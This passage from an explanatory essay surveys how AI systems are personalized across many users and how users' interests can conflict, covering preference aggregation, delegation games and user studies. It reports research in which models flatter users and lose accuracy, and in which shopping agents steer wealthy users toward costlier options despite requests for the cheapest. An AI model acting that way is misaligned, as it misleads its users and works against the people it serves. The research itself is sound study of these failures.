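# Personalization and rival interests among users of one AI system

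## How one AI system serves many users

Personalization means adapting one AI system's behavior to each user. A company that runs a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini trains a small number of models to serve a very large number of people, who want different things. Some of their differences are matters of taste. If one user likes short answers and another likes long ones, the same system can adapt to both. Other differences are conflicts. Two users who want a clinic's last free appointment on Friday cannot both have it, however well the system knows them, and it is much less obvious what personalization can do in that case.

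The provider is the company that trains and runs the system. A user's assistant is the system as it acts for that user, and two users' assistants may run on the same model.

### One score for everybody

A language model is a program that writes by predicting how a text continues. Its provider first trains it on a vast amount of text to make it fluent, then makes it useful by training it on people's judgments of its answers. This second stage usually uses reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see a prompt and two answers and pick the better one. The provider uses many of these choices to fit a reward model, a separate program that scores any answer with a single number. The provider then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, without letting its writing change too much.

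The canonical way to fit the reward model, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is the Bradley–Terry model, which treats every answer as having a hidden strength and people's choices as noisy readings of it. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%.

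The formula has no term for who is choosing. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. The fitted lead of the direct answer is then about 0.4. It would be the same if every rater chose the direct answer 60% of the time. Later training can turn this modest lead into a model that almost always answers directly. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the ideal result of that training is to multiply the odds between two answers by e^(β × lead), where β sets how strongly the training favors the answer with the lead. With β at 10, a model that initially gave both kinds of answer equally often would give the direct one 98% of the time.

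When there are more than two possible answers, the combined score favors compromise. Halpern and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does, given unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. The Borda count is an old voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the vote in head-to-head comparisons with the others. Suppose 55 of 100 people rank a blunt answer first, a balanced one second and a cautious one last, while the other 45 put balanced first, cautious second and blunt last. The blunt answer beats each rival 55 to 45, so it averages 55%. The balanced answer loses to the blunt one, but everybody prefers it to the cautious one, so it averages 72.5% and wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes from the same result that models that feel like "the safe average" can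 come from the statistics of training as well as from deliberate safety work.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, consider a simpler case, where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A model that cannot tell users apart can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of them unhappy every time, or mix the answers in proportion, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. They then recast the problem as a game. A player who must choose the answer before learning who is asking can please 51% of users at best, while a player who learns this before choosing can please all of them, if each user always prefers the same answer. Knowing who is asking never leads to worse results on average, which is the basic argument for personalization. In this game, the answer one user gets has no effect on any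 other user.

### Ways to personalize

The simplest way to personalize a model for each user is to leave the model unchanged and add to the text it reads. The provider's software inserts standing instructions that the user wrote, facts from earlier conversations, and perhaps a short description of the person before the user's message. The model takes this text into account as it would any other, and deleting it removes the personalization. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *PRISM-X* that most deployed systems work this way. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory holds a user's preferences, projects and constraints, and the company designed it for hundreds of millions of users over several years. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes a feature that draws on the user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, if the user turns it on.

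Another way to personalize a model is to change its weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model writes. A full copy of the model for each user would cost far too much, so engineers add a small set of weights instead, commonly through low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million numbers, they freeze the table and train two smaller ones, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. The software adds the product of these two tables to the frozen one. The smaller tables hold about 65,000 numbers in total. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, put additions of this general kind at under 1% of a model's parameters.

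In the setup that Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) used for comparison in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, each user's private addition to the model (a LoRA) has 4.19 million numbers, so a million users would need more than four trillion. They found that much of such an addition is not personal. Thirty-two directions of change, learned from other users, captured between 54% and 68% of the adjustment (measured by its squared size) in the additions of users held out from that learning. Random directions captured under 1%. Their system therefore keeps a shared bank of adjustments. It selects a handful based on the user's history, weights each one according to the current question, and makes a final correction using a private code of eight numbers. It beat eight alternatives, including private LoRAs, on all six tasks tested.

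A provider can also personalize the reward model. Barreto and colleagues write each user's score for an answer as a weighted sum, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, in which the features f are shared by all users and the weights w are specific to one user. The model learns the features from many raters' comparisons, and they need not match anything a person could name. For a new user, the features stay fixed and a few comparisons are enough to estimate the weights. Their analysis shows that with a fixed number of raters, some error remains no matter how many comparisons each one makes, so it is better to spread the comparisons across many raters. The personal score can guide further training or, in some systems that Guan and colleagues describe, steer the model's choice of words as it writes.

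Researchers have mostly tested the training-based methods on simulated users. Kirk and colleagues instead recruited 530 people in 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which: a plain one, one with a description of the person in its prompt, one further trained on everyone's pooled ratings, and one whose training also gave it a learned code for that person. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the plain one and the individual model 5.8 points above it. Most of the gain came from learning from a wide range of people, and only about 1.5 points came from telling them apart. The model with the description in its prompt scored 3.6 points below the plain one, largely because it wrote shorter answers. All four were versions of Llama with 8 or 70 billion parameters, well behind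 the leading models of late 2026, so the poor result for prompts may not hold for newer models. Both further-trained models also flattered people more, and people rated them higher for it.

### Memory and surveys in practice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined how personalization affects people who use a system repeatedly. It followed 992 people who spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days asking a model for advice about their relationships. Each day had a set topic, such as personal boundaries or a difficult conversation they needed to have. In the control group, the model kept nothing from one day to the next. In the memory group, it received a running summary of what the participant had told it on earlier days. In the survey group, it received a profile that another model had written from a long questionnaire on personality, politics,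 hobbies and recent life events. In both personalized groups, the model had instructions to use only relevant details and to work them in without announcing them. For example, a user who likes spicy food and new cuisines should hear about the new Thai restaurant rather than "going out for dinner."

Both personalized groups rated their model as much more tailored to them than the control group did, by 0.67 standard deviations for memory and 0.79 for the survey. But while people felt closer to the model over the week and found it more competent and useful, the control group did so just as much. Personalization also did not make people accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

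The differences that did appear depended on the method. The number of personal facts people disclosed rose faster in the memory group than in the control group. At the end of the week, the survey group was more comfortable than the control group asking human experts for advice. On the first day, both personalized groups were less inclined to take the model's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people find a model presumptuous when it seems to know them too soon. That explanation can hardly be complete, because the memory group's model had no information about its users on the first day. They acknowledge that the wording of that model's instructions may account for the difference.

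All these measures concern only the participants, who were thinking through quarrels and hard conversations with partners, relatives and friends. The study did not collect those people's accounts of how things turned out.

### Assistants that act

An assistant that acts for a user can affect other people more directly than one that only gives advice, because advice affects them only through what the user decides to do with it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), ChatGPT Work became able in August 2026 to complete tasks on some websites where the user has an account, and to start work when a new email or team chat message arrives. Some steps still require the user's approval.

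An assistant with these abilities could book the Friday appointment itself. The slot would then be unavailable to every other user, including those whose assistants run on the same model and were also looking for it. Similarly, an assistant that buys something changes what is left for other buyers. When an assistant negotiates, a better price for its user can be a worse one for the other side, which may be another user with their own assistant. Knowing its user well makes an assistant better at all of these tasks, but whether other people should welcome that depends on what the assistant is getting and from whom.

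Economists have terms for such effects. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for one person. A user might give a morning appointment a utility of 10 and an evening one a utility of 4. A Pareto improvement is a change that helps someone and harms no one, such as larger type on the screen of a reader with weak eyes. An externality is an effect on others that a person doesn't take into account when making a decision. For example, if someone's assistant reserves tables at four restaurants and cancels three at the last minute, other diners may miss out on those tables. An equilibrium is a situation in which no party can do better by changing only its own behavior. At a concert where everyone is standing, no one gains by sitting down alone, even if they would all be happier seated.

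### Two views of what is hard

Gârbacea argues that providers should have models learn each person's preferences instead of training them for an "average user" who matches no real person. Someone with minority preferences on formality, length and level of detail gets a worse fit on all three. Gârbacea calls personalization "a genuine Pareto improvement" because these users gain and the majority loses nothing. This is persuasive for a model's tone or technical depth, because one user's setting doesn't affect anyone else's. The evidence on how much personalization helps is mixed. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark that includes predicting how a given person would rate or label something, but the participants in *PRISM-X* saw only a small benefit from individual tailoring in conversation.

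Gârbacea would allow personalization of behavior with mainly internal effects, such as style, but would keep behavior with external effects the same for all users, such as factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms third parties. An ordinary booking fits neither category. It affects other people, but nobody would want a rule that made every assistant book identically.

*AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), a forum post by a researcher in evolutionary psychology, argues that work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, tends to imagine either a single user or all of humanity. According to the post, most of the trouble lies between these cases, where one system serves a group whose interests partly overlap and partly conflict. For example, a household robot might work for two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and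 a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. An AI might also advise a platoon whose lieutenant, sergeants and soldiers all want to win and survive but differ in their careers, families and appetite for risk. Nearby civilians also have a stake, though they may not have been consulted. The post argues that if people are not aligned with each other, it will be very hard to align any system with "humans in general".

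Several readers thought this too gloomy. One replied that the world could be improved in ways that would please almost everyone, such as saving someone who is dying of cancer. The psychologist agreed in principle but doubted that this would work in practice, since people cannot even agree to put serious public money into research on extending life. Another reader attributed most conflict to scarcity, which they hoped AI could relieve by making energy plentiful. Plentiful energy might well calm a dispute over heating bills, but it would not help two people who share a thermostat and want different temperatures.

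## Different tastes that separate versions can satisfy

Let π_i be everything the system does for user i, such as the answers it writes and the tone it takes. A user's utility could depend on what the system does for everybody, written as u_i(π_1, π_2, …, π_n). Preferences are separable if each user's utility depends only on what the system does for that user, written as u_i(π_i). Someone who likes short answers has a separable preference if they don't care how long other people's answers are.

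With separable preferences, the provider can give all users their favorite versions at the same time. For each user i, let π_i* be the version that user likes best, so that u_i(π_i*) ≥ u_i(π_i) for every version π_i the provider could supply. If the provider supplies π_i* to each user i, no other arrangement could give any user more, because u_i depends only on user i's own version. This arrangement also maximizes the weighted sum w_1u_1 + … + w_nu_n for any positive weights, so nobody needs to choose how much weight each user gets.

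The proof also assumes that the provider can supply any combination of versions. This is nearly true for tone and length, because the provider can set them with a line of instructions, which takes almost no extra computing power. The assumption would fail if everyone preferred a slow, expensive model and the provider had too few chips to run it for all of them at once.

### One policy for a hundred users

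Suppose 100 users divide in the same proportions as in Gârbacea's example, so that 60 want direct answers and 40 want caveats. Each user gets a utility of 1 from the kind of answer they want and 0 from the other. A fixed policy that answers directly a fraction p of the time, and with caveats otherwise, produces a total utility of 60p + 40(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 60 when p is 1. Separate versions for the two groups produce a total of 100.

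Now suppose the 40 who want caveats care more about getting them, perhaps because overconfident medical advice has hurt them before, and so get a utility of 3. Always answering directly still produces 60, but always adding caveats produces 120, so adding caveats is now the best single policy. To work that out, the provider has to know how strongly people feel, on a scale that compares one person with another. Separate versions produce 180, and the provider can assign them without knowing how strongly anyone feels.

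Users also have a reason to exaggerate when they share a policy. If the provider adds up reported utilities, someone who wants direct answers does better by reporting a 10 than a 1. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a procedure removes every reason to misreport exactly when it gives each user their favorite option from a menu that depends only on other people's reports. A simple majority vote meets this condition, but it ignores how strongly people prefer an answer. In the example, it would choose direct answers, for a total of 60 when 120 was available. With separate versions, each user's menu is the provider's whole range, whatever anyone else reports, so the provider gets honest answers without giving up any utility.

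### Learning one reward from several types of user

A provider may still want a single policy because it can't tell who is asking or wants one standard of truth or safety for everyone. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) ask what such a policy should aim for and whether a provider can learn it from people's choices. Their model has several types of user, each with its own reward for every answer. Users choose between answers according to the difference in their type's rewards, as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

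They prove that, under mild conditions, a weighted sum is the only way to combine the types' rewards that gives a definite ranking of answers, because choices reveal only the differences between rewards. The plain average is the natural weighted sum to use. Suppose answer 1 has a reward of 3 for type A and 0 for type B, while answer 2 has a reward of 1 for both. A rule that protects the worst-off type picks answer 2. Adding 5 to both of type B's rewards would not change any of type B's choices, but the rule would then pick answer 1. The average favors answer 1 in both cases.

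Standard training does not find the answer with the best average. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with summaries of different lengths and three equally common types of reader:

| Type of reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries tie for the best average. Direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, favors medium summaries because it follows the Borda count, as reward-model training does. Medium summaries win slightly more than half of their comparisons, though only type C likes them best, and only by a little. Separate versions would give A a long summary, B a short one and C a medium one, for an average of 3.

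The Borda count also depends on which answers appear in the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and found that showing some options more often than others could change the ranking in 306 of them and the winner in 136. The problem remains even with unlimited comparisons.

Their most important result for a provider is that nobody can learn from anonymous choices how answers rank by average reward. The 60/40 split could come from either of two populations with opposite rankings. In the first, everyone slightly prefers direct answers, with a lead of 0.4, and picks them 60% of the time. In the second, three quarters of people prefer direct answers with a lead of about 1.4 and pick them 80% of the time, while the other quarter prefer caveats with a lead of 6 and almost never pick anything else, so direct answers again get 60% of all choices.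 The average lead is 0.4 in favor of direct answers in the first population, but about 0.5 in favor of caveats in the second.

A later paper, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026), gets around this by using how long raters take to choose as well as what they choose. It models a decision as a random walk that drifts toward the preferred answer and ends when it reaches a threshold. Strong preferences make the drift faster, so the quarter who badly want caveats would tend to answer quickly. With both choices and times, a suitably weighted average recovers the average preference even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. The method assumes that all raters have the same threshold, meaning that they are equally cautious before committing, and the standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response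 times.

The other way to solve this problem is to find out each rater's type. If people of every type judge each pair of answers, the pairs on which they all agree are enough to find the average lead. Each type's odds of choosing A over B are e^lead, so the odds of everyone choosing A rather than everyone choosing B are the product of these odds, e^(sum of leads). Dividing the sum by the number of types gives the average. This wastes a lot of data, but Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct method that reliably finds the best policy has to discard every pair on which the types disagree. They suggest fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the scores instead. But if a provider that has done this can also tell which type is asking, it doesn't need to average, because it can use that type's model to choose the answer.

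### Competition between providers

A provider may be able to satisfy each user separately but not want to. For example, a drug company that sponsors an assistant for doctors might prefer that they prescribe its products. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when competition between such providers would still serve every user well. In their model, each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its model replies to anything a user might write. Each user then chooses a provider, talks to its model and takes an action a_i. How well this turns out depends on the action and on a state of the world y, such as a patient's illness, about which the providers have information.

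They compare two versions of the game. In the personalized game, a provider can commit to a different rule for each user, and users see only the rules meant for them. In the anonymous game, each provider commits to one public rule for everybody, as the publisher of a freely downloadable model does.

The main theorem needs a condition called Weak Market Alignment. Provider j's utility must split into a sum over users,

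λ_j1 F_j1(a_1, y) + λ_j2 F_j2(a_2, y) + …,

where F_ji measures how much provider j likes user i's action and λ_ji is the weight it puts on that user. Each user's utility must in turn be a sum of the same terms across providers,

w_1i F_1i(a_i, y) + w_2i F_2i(a_i, y) + …,

with no negative weights. The theorem allows for constants and small errors in both. Suppose one drug company gains whenever a doctor gives its drug to a patient whom it suits, and a second company gains in the same way from its own drug. Neither company cares about the other's patients. A doctor who cares equally about all of them has a utility equal to the sum of the two, so the condition holds although no company shares the doctor's goals.

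Under this condition, every user in every equilibrium of the personalized game does about as well as they would with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information all the providers share. The proof is by contradiction. If some doctor did worse, any of the companies could offer this doctor the rule that a perfectly aligned provider would use, and the doctor would switch to it without changing anyone else's conversation. In an equilibrium no company can gain by making this offer, so none of the F terms for this doctor would rise. The doctor's utility is a sum of those terms with no negative weights, so it would not rise either, which contradicts the assumption that the doctor was doing worse.

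In the anonymous game, the same condition is not enough. Collina and colleagues construct a case with two users who both need to know y and who will opt out, for a tiny utility, if they learn nothing. With one choice of payoffs, provider 1 gets 1/4 if user 1 acts correctly and 3/4 if user 2 opts out, and provider 2 gets the same with the users swapped. If both providers reveal nothing, each gets 3/4. A public rule that informed both users would leave its provider with 1/4, so silence is an equilibrium. In the personalized game, provider 1 would inform user 1 and provider 2 would inform user 2. Each provider would get only 1/4, less than under silence, but neither could avoid this alone.

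An AI system that follows a public rule can still personalize by first asking users who they are, then giving each the conversation that suits them best. Collina and colleagues show that providers have reason to do this if their own utility is a weighted sum of their users' utilities and losing one round of conversation does little harm. Users have no reason to lie, because a truthful answer gets them the conversation that is best for them.

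All of this concerns separable preferences. A user's utility in the model is u_i(a_i, y), which does not depend on any other user's action. Collina and colleagues state this explicitly when they consider the arrival of a new user. With personalization, the newcomer cannot weaken the guarantee for existing users, however strange the newcomer's preferences. That result would be surprising if the newcomer could take something the others wanted.

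The theorem therefore does not apply to the last Friday appointment. Whether calling the clinic at eight helps depends on whether someone else called at 7:59, so the function has to include the other patient's action. The benchmark fails too, since a perfectly aligned provider would win the slot for whichever patient it served, and the theorem would have to guarantee the slot to both. Voting is a less obvious case. Collina and colleagues mention providers that want users to vote for a particular candidate. Their guarantee covers a user whose utility comes from voting in line with their own views, but not one who cares who wins, because the result depends on everyone's votes and a well-informed vote may still go to the losing side.

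### Internal and external effects

Gârbacea tries to draw a similar line by looking at what the system does, with a rule that a provider may personalize only behavior with mainly internal effects. Gârbacea lists style, tone and emphasis as internal. Value-laden topics and vulnerable users form a middle category, in which personalization needs transparency, user control and other safeguards.

Changing a model's tone can change its answers, though tone should be the easiest taste to satisfy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. The models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad. Training three of the models on cold, concise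 replies did not reduce accuracy comparably. All five models date from 2024, so the effect may be smaller in late-2026 models. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that models with access to a user's history often give answers that fit the user's earlier statements better than the facts. A provider that offers a warm version and a neutral one therefore has to check the accuracy of each.

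Factual accuracy should stay constant across versions because users can't easily tell when their own version is wrong. External effects are a weaker reason, since a wrong answer about the dose of a medicine harms mainly the person who asked.

Flattery is harder to classify as a taste that separate versions can satisfy, because users like it but some of its harms fall on other people. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a model that either did or did not take their side too readily. Those who talked to the flattering model were about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. Across the experiments, people also trusted the flattering replies more. A separate experiment used prepared replies and varied their tone independently of whether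 they took the user's side. A warm, humanlike tone made no significant difference to people's willingness to make amends. This is compatible with the results of Ibrahim and colleagues, because training a model to be warm, as they did, also made it more likely to agree with users who were wrong.

How gently the system criticizes a user can affect other people, even though it may look like a choice of tone and emphasis, which the rule would leave to the user. For example, a partner is worse off if gentle criticism means the user never apologizes. If the partner also uses the system, the two users' preferences are not separable, because the partner has a stake in what the system does for the user.

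Help in winning the Friday appointment clearly has an external effect, so under the rule it must be universal. Since each assistant seeks the slot for a different patient, this probably means that all assistants must obey the same limits, not that they must all do the same thing. None may give a false name, invent an emergency or book five slots in order to keep one. These are good limits, and an assistant that respects them does nothing wrong by calling early, though it still leaves another patient without an appointment. The rule can separate fair help from unfair help, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between two patients who have equally fair help and want the same slot.

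One could argue that losing a fair race is not a harm, so the effect shouldn't count as external. Gârbacea's wording gives this some support, since the examples of universal behavior include "content harming third parties" and not everything that affects them. The provider could then personalize booking freely, but an effect on others would no longer mark the limit of personalization, and the rule wouldn't specify how two patients' assistants should treat each other.

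Separate versions of a political answer can give readers the arguments in the order they prefer. A conservative may want the case against a tax increase first, and a socialist the case for it. A single policy serves some groups worse than others. When Collina and colleagues compared language models' survey answers with those of American political groups, people who described themselves as very conservative were consistently the hardest to match, even with the best blend of several models. But separate versions also affect other people, because citizens act on what they read. Gârbacea warns that assistants which keep confirming people's opinions could wear away the common facts that public debate needs. A hundred million slanted answers might change an election, even though each one has almost no effect on anyone but its reader. A shared policy has a similar problem. Gârbacea cites research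 in which extensive use of language models was followed by a rise of nearly 70% in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. A sensible compromise is to keep the figures the same for everyone, let users choose which arguments come first, and always include the opposing case. Some people will still dislike what other people's assistants tell them, and they can't change that by adjusting their own.

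Religious advice is often easier to personalize than one might expect of a value-laden topic. A Catholic and a Muslim who ask what they may eat during a fast need different answers, so accuracy requires personalization. The model should still give both users the same account of what each tradition teaches, including where its own authorities disagree. The advice about fasting mainly affects the person who fasts. A parent who asks whether to attend a daughter's wedding to someone of another faith may also want advice from within the tradition, and is entitled to it, but that advice affects the daughter too.

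Whether tutoring one student for an exam harms another depends on how the school grades. If the school passes everyone who scores at least 70%, an assistant can explain photosynthesis in the way each student finds clearest without taking anything from the others. If the school instead gives its top grade to the best 10 students out of 100, tutoring that lifts a student from fifteenth place to eighth takes the top grade from whoever was tenth. A single rule works well for cheating, which a provider can forbid to everyone in both schools. It works less well for honest tutoring, because the same explanation can harm other students in one school and not in the other.

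## A test for interests that cannot all be satisfied

The two schools differ in which outcomes are possible. Students can all get the best result at the school where everyone above 70% passes, but not at the one where only ten get the top grade. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a way to calculate this kind of difference.

In a delegation game, each user hands all their decisions to one assistant, and only the assistants act. Their actions together produce an outcome s, which gives user i a utility of u_i(s). This utility can depend on anything in the outcome, including what other users get, so preferences need not be separable. Each assistant has its own utility function, which describes what it pursues. An assistant is faithful if it ranks all outcomes, and all gambles between outcomes, as its user does.

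Three averages then matter:

- Ideal welfare is the average of every user's best possible utility, max u_i(s), where each user may have a different outcome in mind.
- Maximal welfare is the highest average utility that any single outcome gives.
- The welfare reached is the average utility in the outcome that the assistants actually bring about.

Maximal welfare can't exceed ideal welfare, because no outcome gives any user more than their own best. The two are equal only if some outcome is best for every user at once. Users have rival interests when there is no such outcome, so that ideal welfare is higher than maximal welfare. The total shortfall from the ideal splits into two parts:

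ideal − reached = (ideal − maximal) + (maximal − reached).

The first bracket is the part of the conflict that the assistants cannot remove, however they behave. The second is the loss they could have avoided by behaving differently.

### Two cars and two roads

In the main example of Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars each choose between road A, an autobahn, and road B, which runs along the beach. Road A is worth 6 and road B is worth 2. If both cars choose the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on A or 2 on B. These are the cars' own payoffs. Suppose for now that the cars are faithful and the passengers have the same payoffs (the first passenger's comes first):

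| | Second car takes A | Second car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes A | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car takes B | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each passenger would most like road A to themselves, which is worth 6, so ideal welfare is 6. They can't both have it, and the best average comes from sending one car down each road, which gives (6 + 2)/2 = 4. The conflict therefore accounts for a gap of 2 between ideal welfare and the best achievable average.

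Faithful cars get their passengers less than 4. If the other car takes A, a car gets its passenger 3 on A and 2 on B. If the other car takes B, it gets 6 on A and 0 on B. Road A is better either way, so both cars take it, and each passenger gets 3. This is the only equilibrium. Each passenger ends up 3 short of 6. The conflict causes 2 of that shortfall, and the other 1 is avoidable.

The avoidable part comes from an externality. When the cars are on different roads, the car on B can gain 1 for its passenger by moving to A, but this costs the other passenger 3. If the cars took turns on A from day to day, each passenger would average 4 instead of 3. Each morning, the car due on B could still gain for its passenger by taking A, so something would have to enforce the agreement. Better personalization would not change this, because both cars already have exact information about what their passengers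 want.

Language models don't always do as well as this equilibrium. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari found that a one-sentence traffic warning led 50 GPT agents to crowd onto one of two identical roads.

### How much faithful assistants can lose

The avoidable loss in the road example is modest, but Sourbut and colleagues prove in their Lemma 2 that in other games it can be almost total, even if every assistant is perfectly faithful and perfectly good at getting what its user wants. They measure the loss as a share of the distance between ideal welfare and the average of every user's worst outcome. For any x above 0, however small, there is a game with two users and two actions in which the only equilibrium loses a share of 1 − x.

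The proof uses a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both do better if neither is selfish than if both are. For example, two researchers' assistants might upload large files overnight through the same slow connection. Each assistant can share the line or flood it with traffic. With x = 0.02, each researcher gets 1 − x/2 = 0.99 if both assistants share. If one floods the line while the other shares, its user gets 1 and the other user gets 0. If both flood it, hardly anything gets through and each researcher gets x/2 = 0.01.

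The outcome can be bad even when the unavoidable conflict is small. Flooding the line is the better reply to sharing, because it yields 1 instead of 0.99, and also to flooding, because it yields 0.01 instead of 0. Two faithful assistants therefore both flood the line. Ideal welfare is 1, maximal welfare is 0.99 and the welfare reached is 0.01, so the unavoidable conflict accounts for a loss of only 0.01, while the avoidable loss is 0.98.

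Sourbut and colleagues use the Traveller's Dilemma to get a similar result for users whose preferences are nearly identical. In a well-known version of this game, two travelers each claim between $2 and $100 for identical lost suitcases. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, with a $2 bonus for whoever made it and a $2 penalty for the other. Both travelers prefer two high claims to two low ones, but each gains by claiming a dollar less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim $2.

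The position paper *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more generally that "alignment does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems need not behave in an aligned way. Its evidence includes a study in which organizations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. The paper concedes that none of the studies it cites established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the agents themselves may have caused some of the trouble. Lemma 2 rules out that explanation by assuming perfect faithfulness, but it shows only that such losses are possible, not how common they are.

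*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gives some evidence of how far separate assistants can fall short of maximal welfare. In one of its tests, 4 to 16 researchers each had an assistant with a queue of jobs to run overnight. The assistants shared a budget of tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, and it was too small for all the jobs. The paper scored each night by the value of the finished jobs, as a share of what the best possible schedule would have achieved. This benchmark stands in for maximal welfare because it already accepts that some jobs can't run. Separate assistants running on Claude Opus 5, which could message one another, reached 30% of it, while a single agent acting for everybody reached 64%.

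Many assistants did nothing, so most of this loss doesn't look like the selfish play of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Among those running on Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved the results at every group size. In a related test, four assistants had to get software fixes merged before a deadline. Opus 5 assistants reached 81% of the best possible value, and 97% when they had a lead, a known order of priority and an early decision about which fix to drop. Avoidable loss can thus come from incentives, as in Lemma 2, or from poor coordination, which can be fairly easy to improve.

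### Assistants that fail their own users

So far the cars have wanted what their passengers want. In the original example of Sourbut and colleagues they don't, because the first passenger prefers the view from the beach road. The passengers' own payoffs are:

| | Second car takes A | Second car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes A | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| First car takes B | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

Both passengers do best when the first car takes B and the second takes A, which gives the first passenger 4 and the second 6. Ideal and maximal welfare are therefore both 5, and these passengers have no rival interests, even though each has a stake in which road the other takes. But the cars still follow the payoffs in the earlier table, so both take A. The passengers get 2 and 3, an average of 2.5, which is half the maximum. If the first car learned its passenger's taste, it would take B, the beach road,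 and both passengers would get their best outcome. Personalization removes the whole loss because the loss came from a car that misjudged its own passenger.

Knowing more about a user doesn't always make an assistant more faithful to them. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested how a shopping assistant behaves when it can find out how rich the user is. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, one for each combination of five traits with two possible values each: wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighborhood. An AI agent searched a fixed catalogue of 200 flights, 200 health insurance plans or 200 doctoral programs in computer science, then recommended five options. Rich and poor users made the same requests and faced the same prices. In each trial, the agent could see either nothing about the user, a full profile, a profile with one trait blocked, or an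 inbox of ten emails from which it could infer the traits.

The study ran about 325,000 trials on 13 models from four families. Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to rich users than to poor ones in every kind of purchase with reliable data. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest overall effect when the full profile was available. The flights it recommended to rich users cost $198 more than those it recommended to poor users, and the insurance cost $284 a month more. The differences for GPT-5.5 were $92 for flights and $122 a month for insurance.

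This doesn't prove that the agents failed anyone because, as Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge, a rich traveler who asks only for "a flight" may well prefer a more comfortable one. A request for the cheapest flight is a clearer test. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones, from a catalogue whose cheapest flight cost $91. An average of five flights will be higher than the lowest fare, but that doesn't explain a $208 gap between users who made the same request. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5 and Opus 4.8, at about $20. An explicit price limit nearly removed it for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

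Blocking the financial part of the profile removed most of the gap. Blocking other traits generally didn't, and could widen it. Hiding the user's job raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month. The gap also appeared when models had no profile and read the user's emails instead. Opus 4.8's gap on flights was $248 when it could open only two emails, compared with $59 when it could read the whole inbox. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that models that can open only a few emails choose the financial ones first, so other information doesn't weaken the effect of the signs of wealth.

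The personal information that makes an assistant useful also lets it act against its user, a problem the researchers call "adversarial delegation". The size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain because the users were fictional, the catalogues were invented, and each trial involved a single request. The models are also older than the leading ones of late 2026.

None of this loss comes from rival interests, because recommending the $91 flight to one user took nothing from the others. An agent that followed its instructions could have given every bargain hunter their best outcome. A real $91 fare has limited seats, though, so two assistants that each faithfully served their user could still compete for the last one.

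### Disagreement and conflict

People easily mistake rival interests for differences of taste. The table below gives an example of each combination, for two users who each value their best possible outcome at 10.

| Tastes | Interests | Example | Ideal welfare | Maximal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Separable | Both like short answers | 10 | 10 |
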